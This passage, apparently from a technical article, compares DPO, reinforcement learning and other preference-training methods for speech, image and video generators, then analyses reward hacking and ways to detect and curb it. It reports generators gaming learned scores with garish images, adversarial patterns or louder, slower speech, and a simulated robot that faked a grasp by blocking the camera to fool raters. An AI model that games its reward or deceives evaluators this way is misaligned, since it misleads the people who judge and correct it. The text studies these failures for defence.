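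The right-hand side contains only probabilities from the generator. If we put it into the logistic rule and call the preferred output A, the loss is −log P, as in RankNet. The generator becomes its own reward model, and an output's score depends on how much more likely it has become since training began.

Suppose A and B are recordings of 500 audio tokens each and β is 0.1. If training makes every token in A 1% more likely and every token in B 1% less likely, these changes add up over the 500 tokens, so the two logarithms are about 5 and −5. The score difference is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that raters prefer A.

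DPO needs only pairs of outputs and a way to calculate their probabilities, so it can run without generating or scoring new outputs. But it then learns only from the outputs in those pairs, which become less relevant as the generator improves.

*SpeechAlign* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by making new pairs after each round of training. Its synthesiser has one network that turns text into a rough sequence of audio tokens and another that fills in the detail. The second network was trained on tokens from real recordings, but in use it receives generated tokens, which makes the speech worse.

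They therefore labelled the tokens of 50,000 real recordings as preferred and labelled generated tokens for the same sentences as rejected. People compared only 100 of these pairs, as a check. They preferred the speech made from real tokens 71% of the time, preferred the speech made from generated tokens 8% of the time and called a tie 21% of the time.

The table shows results on test sentences from the same collection of recordings. People rated quality and similarity to the target voice from 1 to 5.

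| Method | Wrong words | Quality | Voice similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.2% | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| More ordinary training on the real recordings | 8.0% | 3.07 | 3.13 |
| Best-of-n selection | 8.0% | 3.40 | 3.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1% | 3.60 | 3.87 |
| DPO, one round | 6.7% | 3.20 | 3.33 |
| DPO, two rounds | 6.2% | 3.67 | 3.40 |
| DPO, three rounds | 6.0% | 3.73 | 3.93 |

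More training on the real recordings alone didn't help, so the improvement came from contrasting them with generated ones. Performance fell in a fourth round of DPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the generated examples had become too similar to the real ones. If so, the network was being trained to reject speech nearly as good as the speech it was supposed to imitate.

DPO also has trouble with short faults, because it normally adjusts a whole recording when only one word is wrong. Yao and colleagues marked the faulty stretch in each recording and calculated the loss only there. With 1,000 training recordings, the share of wrong characters in Chinese fell from 8.26% to 3.92%, and the share of wrong words in English from 6.97% to 3.15%. Ordinary DPO lowered them only to 7.76% and 6.54%.

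The preferred recordings were chosen using automatic scores, though, including one for intelligibility, so it isn't surprising that intelligibility improved most. The predicted naturalness of the Chinese speech rose only from 3.74 to 3.83.

### How the methods compare

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct recent comparison, using the same generator, reward and number of images per prompt for every method. For DPO, they treated the highest-scoring image in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. They also tried ordinary training on the best image in each group, and training on all the images with more weight on higher-scoring ones.

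Reinforcement learning performed best by a large margin, both with PickScore and with the program that checked objects. DPO came second when the improving generator supplied new images every 40 steps, and did worse when all the images came from the original generator. Setting DPO's β too low could make training collapse.

This is good evidence that new outputs help, but weaker evidence for reinforcement learning in general. The researchers were testing their own method, measured success by the score it was maximising, and didn't include direct gradients.

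The ranking is less clear in SpeechAlign, where people judged the results. Reinforcement learning beat a single round of DPO on both quality and similarity, but three rounds of DPO slightly beat reinforcement learning. With speakers from a different collection, reinforcement learning again scored higher, at 3.53 against 3.47 for quality and 3.80 against 3.60 for similarity. Six people rated the speech, so I wouldn't read much into gaps of 0.1.

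DPO is still common in speech synthesis, and online reinforcement learning is more recent, according to *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks* (2026). DPO is also attractive when human comparisons are scarce. Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *Seeing Through Preferences*, train image generators with 7,459 human-labelled pairs and make extra pairs by damaging the preferred image in controlled ways. Like the random chords used to train ReaLchords, these extra pairs mainly teach a generator to avoid obvious faults.

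A reasonable choice therefore depends mostly on practical limits:

| Method | What it needs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | A generator whose outputs vary | You can't retrain the generator, or want to test a reward model |
| Search | A few adjustable settings | You need one fixed result, especially from a physical device |
| Reinforcement learning | Many new outputs, and a probability for each action | You have many prompts and enough computing power |
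| Direct gradients | Derivatives all the way from the score to the weights | The outputs are continuous, like images, and you can watch closely for odd results |
| DPO | Pairs of outputs and their probabilities | You have good comparisons but little computing power |

### How this relates to RLHF

RLHF is best known from language models, but other systems combine the same parts in different ways. The table compares the android pipeline with the 2017 work on simulated robots, MusicRL and typical language-model training.

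| | Android (HAPI) | Simulated robots, 2017 | MusicRL, user comparisons | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Up to 20,628 | 700 per task | 300,000 | Often under 100,000 |
| New comparisons during training? | No | Yes | No | Sometimes, in rounds |
| What changes | Motor commands | The policy's weights | The generator's weights | The language model's weights |
| What limits drift | The face's physical range | New comparisons of current behaviour | KL penalty and early stopping | KL penalty |

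The android had about five times as many comparisons for each emotion as a simulated robot had for each task. But the android's comparisons covered only 100 existing faces, while the robots' raters also saw the policy's latest movements.

A KL penalty wouldn't make sense for the android, because the search is for a single setting and there is no distribution of outputs to preserve. The limits of its motors prevent impossible faces, but the search can still choose a strange face that scores well.

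Whether a system counts as RLHF depends on the definition. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) lists the three parts described earlier. The simulated robots and the version of MusicRL trained on user comparisons have all three, so they count as RLHF. The image generator that Liu and colleagues trained with PickScore also counts, although PickScore's comparisons came from people using other image generators. When Liu and colleagues used the object-checking program instead of PickScore, they were doing reinforcement learning without human feedback.

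HAPI uses human comparisons and a reward model trained with the same loss as in RLHF, but no reinforcement learning. The same is true of best-of-n selection with a reward model trained on raters' judgments. Direct gradient methods are closer to RLHF because they train the generator on the learned reward, but they use ordinary backpropagation instead of reinforcement learning.

Whether DPO on human comparisons counts as RLHF is disputed. Broukhim and colleagues treat it as a form of RLHF with an implicit reward model. This is reasonable because DPO starts from the same goal, but it stretches the term to cover training without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning.

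Other systems use reinforcement learning without human feedback. In *ESARM*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model for animated faces with the usual pairwise loss, but ranked the clips by how much noise they had added to the generator's choices. The *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) from the speech company Inworld describes a reward that combines word error rate, similarity to the speaker's voice and a predicted quality score.

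SpeechAlign belongs with these systems because people checked only a sample of its pairs. The first version of the paper called the method "learning from human feedback", but the published version uses the more accurate term "preference optimization".

Unlike the 2017 system, MusicRL also used only comparisons collected before training. These came from users of a different version of MusicLM, so the reward model had to score music unlike any those users had heard. Cideron and colleagues suggest repeatedly collecting comparisons of the generator's latest music as a clear next improvement.

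## When a high score no longer means a better output

A generator trained on a fixed reward model can keep raising its score after its outputs have stopped improving. This can happen for four reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Choosing the highest score favours outputs that the reward model overrates. Training leads the generator to produce outputs unlike any that raters compared. The reward model may have learned a cue that was only correlated with what raters preferred, such as bright colours. Raters are also sometimes mistaken.

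### Selection favours errors

Suppose an output's score is its true quality plus a random error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We make 16 outputs and keep the one with the highest score.

1. The variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2 = 1.41.
2. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5.
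3. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each makes up half of any given score.
4. The winner's average quality is therefore 2.5 / 2 = 1.25.

The highest-scoring output appears 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical output but is only 1.25 better. The reward model's errors average 0 across all outputs, but they are positive on average among winners because an error that raises an output's score helps it win. If the error has a variance of *v* instead of 1, the real gain is 1.77 / √(1 + v) and the apparent gain is 1.77 × √(1 + v), so as the reward model becomes less accurate, the apparent gain rises and the real gain falls.

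Errors of this kind exaggerate the improvement but don't reverse it, and the best of 1,000 outputs is still better than the best of 16. For quality to fall, some bad outputs must get extremely high scores. Suppose that 1 output in 1,000 has a fault that lowers its quality to −3 but raises its score to 8:

| Outputs to choose from | Chance of picking a faulty one | Average score | Average quality |
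|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.7 | −1.1 |

The score rises with every row, while quality peaks and then drops below that of a randomly chosen output. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found curves of this shape for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a larger reward model in place of human raters.

Reinforcement learning can also magnify small errors. The group method described earlier divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so scores of 20.00, 20.01, 20.02 and 20.03 have the same effect on training as scores of 20, 21, 22 and 23. When the images in a group are almost equally good, the differences between their scores are mostly error, but they affect training as much as real differences in quality would. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes a failure in training with HPSv2 to this problem.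 The score kept rising, but around step 160 the images became severely over-saturated. Rewarding each image for how often it won comparisons within its group, instead of for its score, made training much more stable.

### Outputs that no rater compared

A reward model's errors can also grow as the generator changes, because the new outputs may differ from the model's training data. The emotion classifier that guided Nikola's poor smiles was trained on human faces, and nobody had compared the endless Pong rallies before a policy began producing them.

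The clearest evidence comes from a video study, *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, in which Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the generator Cosmos2.5 with two existing reinforcement learning methods. The reward was the average of three learned scores, for visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt. After 256 rounds of training, voters compared the new videos with the original generator's without knowing which was which.

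Across three such runs, the voters preferred the trained generator's videos only 4–8% of the time and the original's 32–84% of the time, and called the rest ties. One training method had produced garish, over-stylised videos that ignored parts of the prompt, and the other had produced blurry, jittery ones. The voters were 15 researchers and the paper proposes a rival method, but bias would not easily explain a loss in 84% of comparisons when the voters didn't know which generator had made each video.

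*Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image greatly raise a classifier's output. A 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 values, so tiny changes can add up. Suppose that changing any one value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes the score by only 0.00001. If all the values change at random, the effects mostly cancel and the score moves by about 0.01, but if every change goes in the direction that raises the score, it rises by 7.9, though the picture looks almost the same.

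Random variation will almost never produce such a pattern, so a test on ordinary images won't reveal the weakness. But training that follows the reward model's gradients pushes images towards such patterns. The same thing happens with sound. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an emotional speech synthesiser, trained with gradients from its reward model, that can raise its reward by adding acoustic artifacts that make the speech sound worse.

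Some faults are easy for people to see but barely affect the score. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with a visible defect. The human preference score HPS ranked the clean image higher in only 53% of pairs, compared with 68% for ImageReward and 42% for a widely used aesthetic score. The researchers then trained a generator with HPS, with an object detector, with both together, or with a model that checks the image against the prompt. In every case it made duplicated limbs and distorted objects, which these rewards barely penalized.

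### Cues that go along with preference

The small network from earlier scores smiles by the height of the mouth corners and the brightness of the picture. Suppose that in every training pair, the preferred picture measures 1 higher on both. Each update then raises both weights by the same amount, even if no rater cared about brightness. The network still predicts the training choices and similar held-out choices well, but a generator can raise its score by brightening the picture without changing the mouth.

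Real image reward models have similar biases. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that HPS-v2.1 gives high scores to smooth, glossy pictures, even when the prompt asks for minimalism. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered a glossy picture's score, bringing the score closer to how people would judge the picture.

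They then measured how training a generator on this score affects the variety of its images. They used 3,200 prompts that ask for particular faces, art styles, layouts or lighting, so a generator that always makes the same kind of picture is not following instructions. The table compares the generator FLUX before and after training with two reinforcement learning methods.

| Measure | Original | After DanceGRPO | After Flow-GRPO |
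|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 score | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 |
| Range of art styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| Variety of layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
| Variety of light and tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |
| Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 |

The method that raised the score most also reduced variety the most on all four measures. After training, the generator produced nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people, and it did not follow requests for black-and-white images.

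Newer reward models have different flaws. *HPSv3* reports less reward hacking with its own score than with three older ones in the same training setup. But Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, give an example from a generator after 500 steps of training on HPSv3. The prompt asked for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, and the generator added an unrequested person. The picture still got a high score, perhaps because raters tend to favor pictures of people. One picture can't show how often this happens, but it shows that HPSv3 can also give a high score to an image that departs from the prompt.

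### Loud, wordy and cheerful speech

In September 2026, *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues) tested six automatic judges of speech for shortcuts by changing one property of a recording at a time and checking whether the judgments changed. Fifteen listeners compared some of the same pairs. The table shows how often the listeners preferred the changed recording, and the average for five of the judges, with a tie counting as half.

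| Change | Automatic judges | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 58% | 61% |
| Same meaning in a wordier sentence | 71% | 55% |
| Happy instead of neutral | 53% | 41% |
| Sad instead of neutral | 40% | 22% |

The judges' preference for wordier sentences is the clearest shortcut, because listeners showed no significant preference. Recording length alone doesn't explain it, since adding silence to the shorter sentence or repeating it didn't help it win. Three of the five judges also significantly favoured happy speech, which listeners tended to like less than neutral speech. The listeners' figures come from only 12 to 18 pairs per row, so small gaps mean little.

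The sixth judge was SpeechJudge's scalar reward model, which scores one recording at a time and is therefore the closest of the six to a Siamese RankNet. Making a clip 6 decibels quieter lowered its score by 0.54 on average, but making it louder had no significant effect. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry rule, a drop of 0.54 means that 63% of raters would prefer the original. Adding a second of silence at each end lowered the score by 2.87, which by the same rule means that 95% would prefer the original. A generator trained on this score could raise its score a lot by trimming silence and avoiding quiet speech.

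This reward model didn't score lively speech higher. Sad and angry recordings scored slightly lower than neutral ones, and happy recordings scored about the same as neutral ones. Wordiness was harder to test, because the model's input also includes the text that the speaker was supposed to say. The wordier recording scored higher 71% of the time with one text and 26% of the time with the other.

The judges' written explanations wouldn't have exposed these habits. One judge, UniSRM, preferred louder clips, but its explanations never used words such as "loud" or "volume". They cited naturalness and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) no matter what had changed.

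A judge can also rely on the text that comes with a recording instead of the sound. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave six audio models recordings, each with a wrong emotion label that supposedly came from an expert classifier. Five of the models named the right emotion at most 10% of the time, compared with 13–47% from the sound alone.

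Clear speech is also a shortcut to a high score. Transcription programs make fewer errors on slow speech, which probably helps explain why Seed-TTS learned to speak slowly and over-carefully. *CosyVoice 2* (2024) reports that its base model spoke more slowly than real recordings, which helped lower its error rate. Further training made the model's speech sound better and closer to the target voice, but could raise its error rate.

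Training a speech synthesiser to reduce transcription errors can also flatten its intonation. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025), training on transcription scores kept improving intelligibility but led to nearly monotone speech. The transcription score doesn't measure intonation, so flattening it didn't lower the reward.

### When raters are mistaken

A reward model can predict its raters' choices perfectly and still lead to bad outputs. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The raters watched through a single camera, and the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object. From that angle, it seemed to be holding the object, so the raters preferred those clips.

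The usual accuracy test would not have revealed this mistake, because the people who judged the held-out comparisons saw the same camera view. A reward model that favoured the fake grasp would have had high pairwise accuracy. More raters would not have helped, since they would have seen the same illusion. Only a different source of information, such as a second camera or a check of whether the object leaves the table, can correct the mistake.

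The preference for louder speech is a milder case. Listeners in the audit preferred the louder clip 61% of the time, even though the speech was otherwise identical and they could have turned up the volume themselves. A reward model trained on such choices learns to give louder clips higher scores.

### How failure shows

The typical sign of reward hacking is that the score keeps rising while the share of comparisons won against the original generator levels off or falls. To measure the gap, we can use the Bradley–Terry rule to turn the gain in score into a predicted win rate. A failing run might look like this invented example:

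| Training step | Average gain in score | Predicted win rate | Win rate with new raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 60% | 58% |
| 200 | 0.9 | 71% | 64% |
| 400 | 1.6 | 83% | 61% |
| 800 | 2.4 | 92% | 47% |

By step 200, the score already overstates the improvement that raters see. Some gap is normal, because selecting for high scores favours outputs that the reward model scores too highly, and new raters may have different tastes. The drop in raters' assessments after step 200 is the more serious sign of a problem. By step 800, the generator is slightly worse than when it started, even though its score is at its highest.

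Pairwise accuracy on the original held-out comparisons stays the same as the generator changes, because neither those comparisons nor the reward model has changed. A test of whether a higher score still means a better output must use the generator's current outputs.

Some automatic checks can help identify when outputs need a closer look. Ye and colleagues found that outputs were mostly hacked once the generator's ordinary training loss had risen by more than 10%. They also suggest watching for a sudden jump in the score or a sharp fall in its spread. Checking each score separately also helps, because an average can hide a drop in one of them. In one of their runs, the average of the three scores rose more than with any other method, but the score for fit to the prompt fell by 16% for videos made from text alone.

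### A checking procedure

The check needs prompts that neither the reward model nor the generator has trained on, and raters who made none of the training comparisons. For a small image project, it could go like this:

1. Before training, set aside 800 prompts and divide them into two halves.
2. Save a copy of the generator at regular intervals.
3. For each saved copy, make one output for every prompt in the first half, and pair it with one from the original generator. Don't pick the best of several, unless users will also get the best of several.
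4. Hide which generator made which output, randomise the sides, and match the loudness of recordings. Ask new raters the original question first, then a question about something the score may miss, such as "Which looks more natural?"
5. Calculate the predicted win rate for each pair from its two scores, average the predictions, and compare the average with the raters' choices.
6. Show raters sets of eight outputs for the same prompt and ask which set is more varied. Single pairs can't reveal that every picture has the same face.
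7. Look through the outputs whose scores rose most but which raters rejected. Make small changes that shouldn't matter, such as 5% more saturation, and see whether the score moves.
8. Choose the copy that raters liked best, then test it once more on the second half of the prompts.

The last step is necessary because the copy with the highest measured win rate was probably a little lucky, so its win rate on the first set of prompts is likely to be too high.

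With 400 comparisons per copy, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. One vote on each of 400 prompts is better than ten votes on each of 40, because the generator may have improved on some prompts and not on others. Checking four copies takes about 2.2 hours of rating time for images, at 5 seconds per comparison, and 6.2 hours for recordings, at 14 seconds. The second question, the sets of eight and the final test take additional time.

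Tests for robots use starting positions or objects that training didn't include, instead of prompts. Raters should see the movement from a camera angle that the original raters didn't have.

### Stopping early and penalising drift

Stopping training early can prevent the drop in quality. It takes little effort, but the right time to stop varies. The images in *Pref-GRPO* collapsed around step 160, while Hong and colleagues' measures collapsed shortly after step 1,200 with a different generator and setup. The score alone can't show when to stop, so raters have to judge the outputs.

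When Ye and colleagues halved the training to 128 rounds and averaged the generator's weights over time, the two older methods gave better results. Voters compared each generator with one trained by the researchers' own method. For videos made from text, the original generator lost by 23 percentage points, while those trained with the older methods lost by only 7 and 11, so the shorter training probably helped. For videos that continue a given image, the original lost by 4 points and the other two by 6 and 13, so training may still have done some harm. These comparisons are indirect and come from one of several settings. Stopping early limits the real improvement and does not fix the faults in the reward model.

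The KL penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. In the earlier example, 1 output in 1,000 has a fault and a score of 8. Even the ideal generator under the penalty makes faulty outputs 4% of the time when β is 2, 52% when β is 1, and more than 99% when β is 0.5. The penalty therefore works only if it is strong enough, but a strong penalty also holds back real progress. *GARDO* (2025) reports that a KL penalty reduced reward hacking, but after 400 steps the generator scored 72% on a test of objects and positions, compared with 95% for the paper's own method.

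Researchers disagree about whether the penalty does more than slow training. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found similar hacking with and without the penalty once the generators had reached similar scores. The Flow-GRPO experiments described earlier found better images with the penalty at the same reward. Those experiments measured image quality, though only with other networks, while Liang, Zhang and Yang judged the images by eye. The effect probably depends on the reward and on how strong the penalty is.

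A diffusion model's KL penalty can also fail because it compares the old and new generators' predictions on noisy images that the new generator produces. If these images are unlike anything the old generator saw in training, its predictions on them are unreliable. Ye and colleagues used a very strong penalty and saw the KL divergence level off, but the videos still developed noisy textures.

Their alternative keeps training the generator on real videos while it learns from the reward. Voters preferred the resulting videos 32% of the time and the original generator's videos 16% of the time. This is a clear improvement on the older methods, but the other 52% of comparisons were ties.

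### Adding more scores

Averaging an ensemble of reward models trained on the same comparisons reduces the errors that differ between the models, but not the errors they share. If raters tended to choose bright pictures, for example, every model will probably give bright pictures higher scores. Suppose all the models share half the error variance in the example of 16 outputs. Averaging four models then raises the real gain from 1.25 to 1.39. Even an unlimited number would raise it only to 1.44, compared with 1.77 for a perfect score.

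Direct tests of ensembles against reward hacking are hard to find for images, speech or robots. Ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a paper cited in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* (2026).

Combining scores that measure different things has better support. When Chen and colleagues added a score for fit to the prompt, Flow-GRPO's range of styles recovered from 0.044 to 0.133 and its variety of tone from 0.168 to 0.316, but both remained below the original generator's 0.179 and 0.408. With DanceGRPO, the same change slightly reduced the range of styles. When Liang, Zhang and Yang trained a generator with a program that checks objects and positions, the generator began leaving out backgrounds. Adding a human preference score brought the backgrounds back and delayed reward hacking, but the generator could still come to rely on shortcuts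 if trained long enough.

Combining several scores doesn't catch a fault that none of them measures. Hong and colleagues therefore built a detector for visible defects from about 200 example images. Adding it to HPS raised the generator's realism from 0.45 to 0.58 on an automatic benchmark and lowered its beauty from 0.61 to 0.55. On the same benchmark, training on HPS alone had already raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45, although it was supposed to have made the pictures less realistic. Human raters would need to resolve this conflict. Like the detector, the hacking penalty used with the Arena votes can only address faults that somebody has already noticed.

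A more direct remedy is to make the reward model harder to exploit. Small random changes to colour and contrast during training, as used for the Arena model, weaken one specific shortcut. Wang and colleagues trained a more robust reward model for emotional speech, and listeners found the resulting speech more expressive and more natural than speech from the comparison systems. For images, Chen and colleagues learned a correction to HPS-v2.1 that works like adding "realistic" to every prompt. A correction removes only the biases it was designed to detect, but the generator trained on the corrected score had a wider range of styles than the original (0.253 against 0.179) and still raised its HPS-v2.1 score to 0.343.

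### New comparisons and better views

The most direct remedy for distribution shift is to have raters compare the generator's current outputs. Once they have rejected an over-saturated picture or an endless rally, the training data contains evidence against it. New comparisons can also stop the reward model from relying on a shortcut such as brightness. If the generator makes bright pictures with bad smiles, raters will reject some of them, and brightness will no longer correlate with preference.

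When optimising a score has made outputs worse, it may not take many new human comparisons to correct them. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* collected 200 new pairs in each round and trained the synthesiser on them with DPO. This restored the intonation that training on transcription scores had flattened. The system earned the highest Elo score from listeners and kept its transcription error rate competitive. The experiment replaced an automatic score with human choices, so it doesn't show how well 200 pairs would repair an existing reward model.

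New comparisons don't help when the raters are mistaken, because each round rewards the same error again. OpenAI's system kept collecting comparisons of the robot's current behaviour, and the robot still learned the fake grasp.

OpenAI's researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for raters to judge how far the hand was from the object. For speech, Huo and colleagues recommend matching the loudness of recordings and trimming silence before automatic judging, and the same steps would keep human raters from favoring loud clips. Both fixes are easy to make before collecting the first comparison, but they work only for tricks that somebody has thought of. For example, the white lines wouldn't help raters judge whether the grip is firm enough to lift the object.
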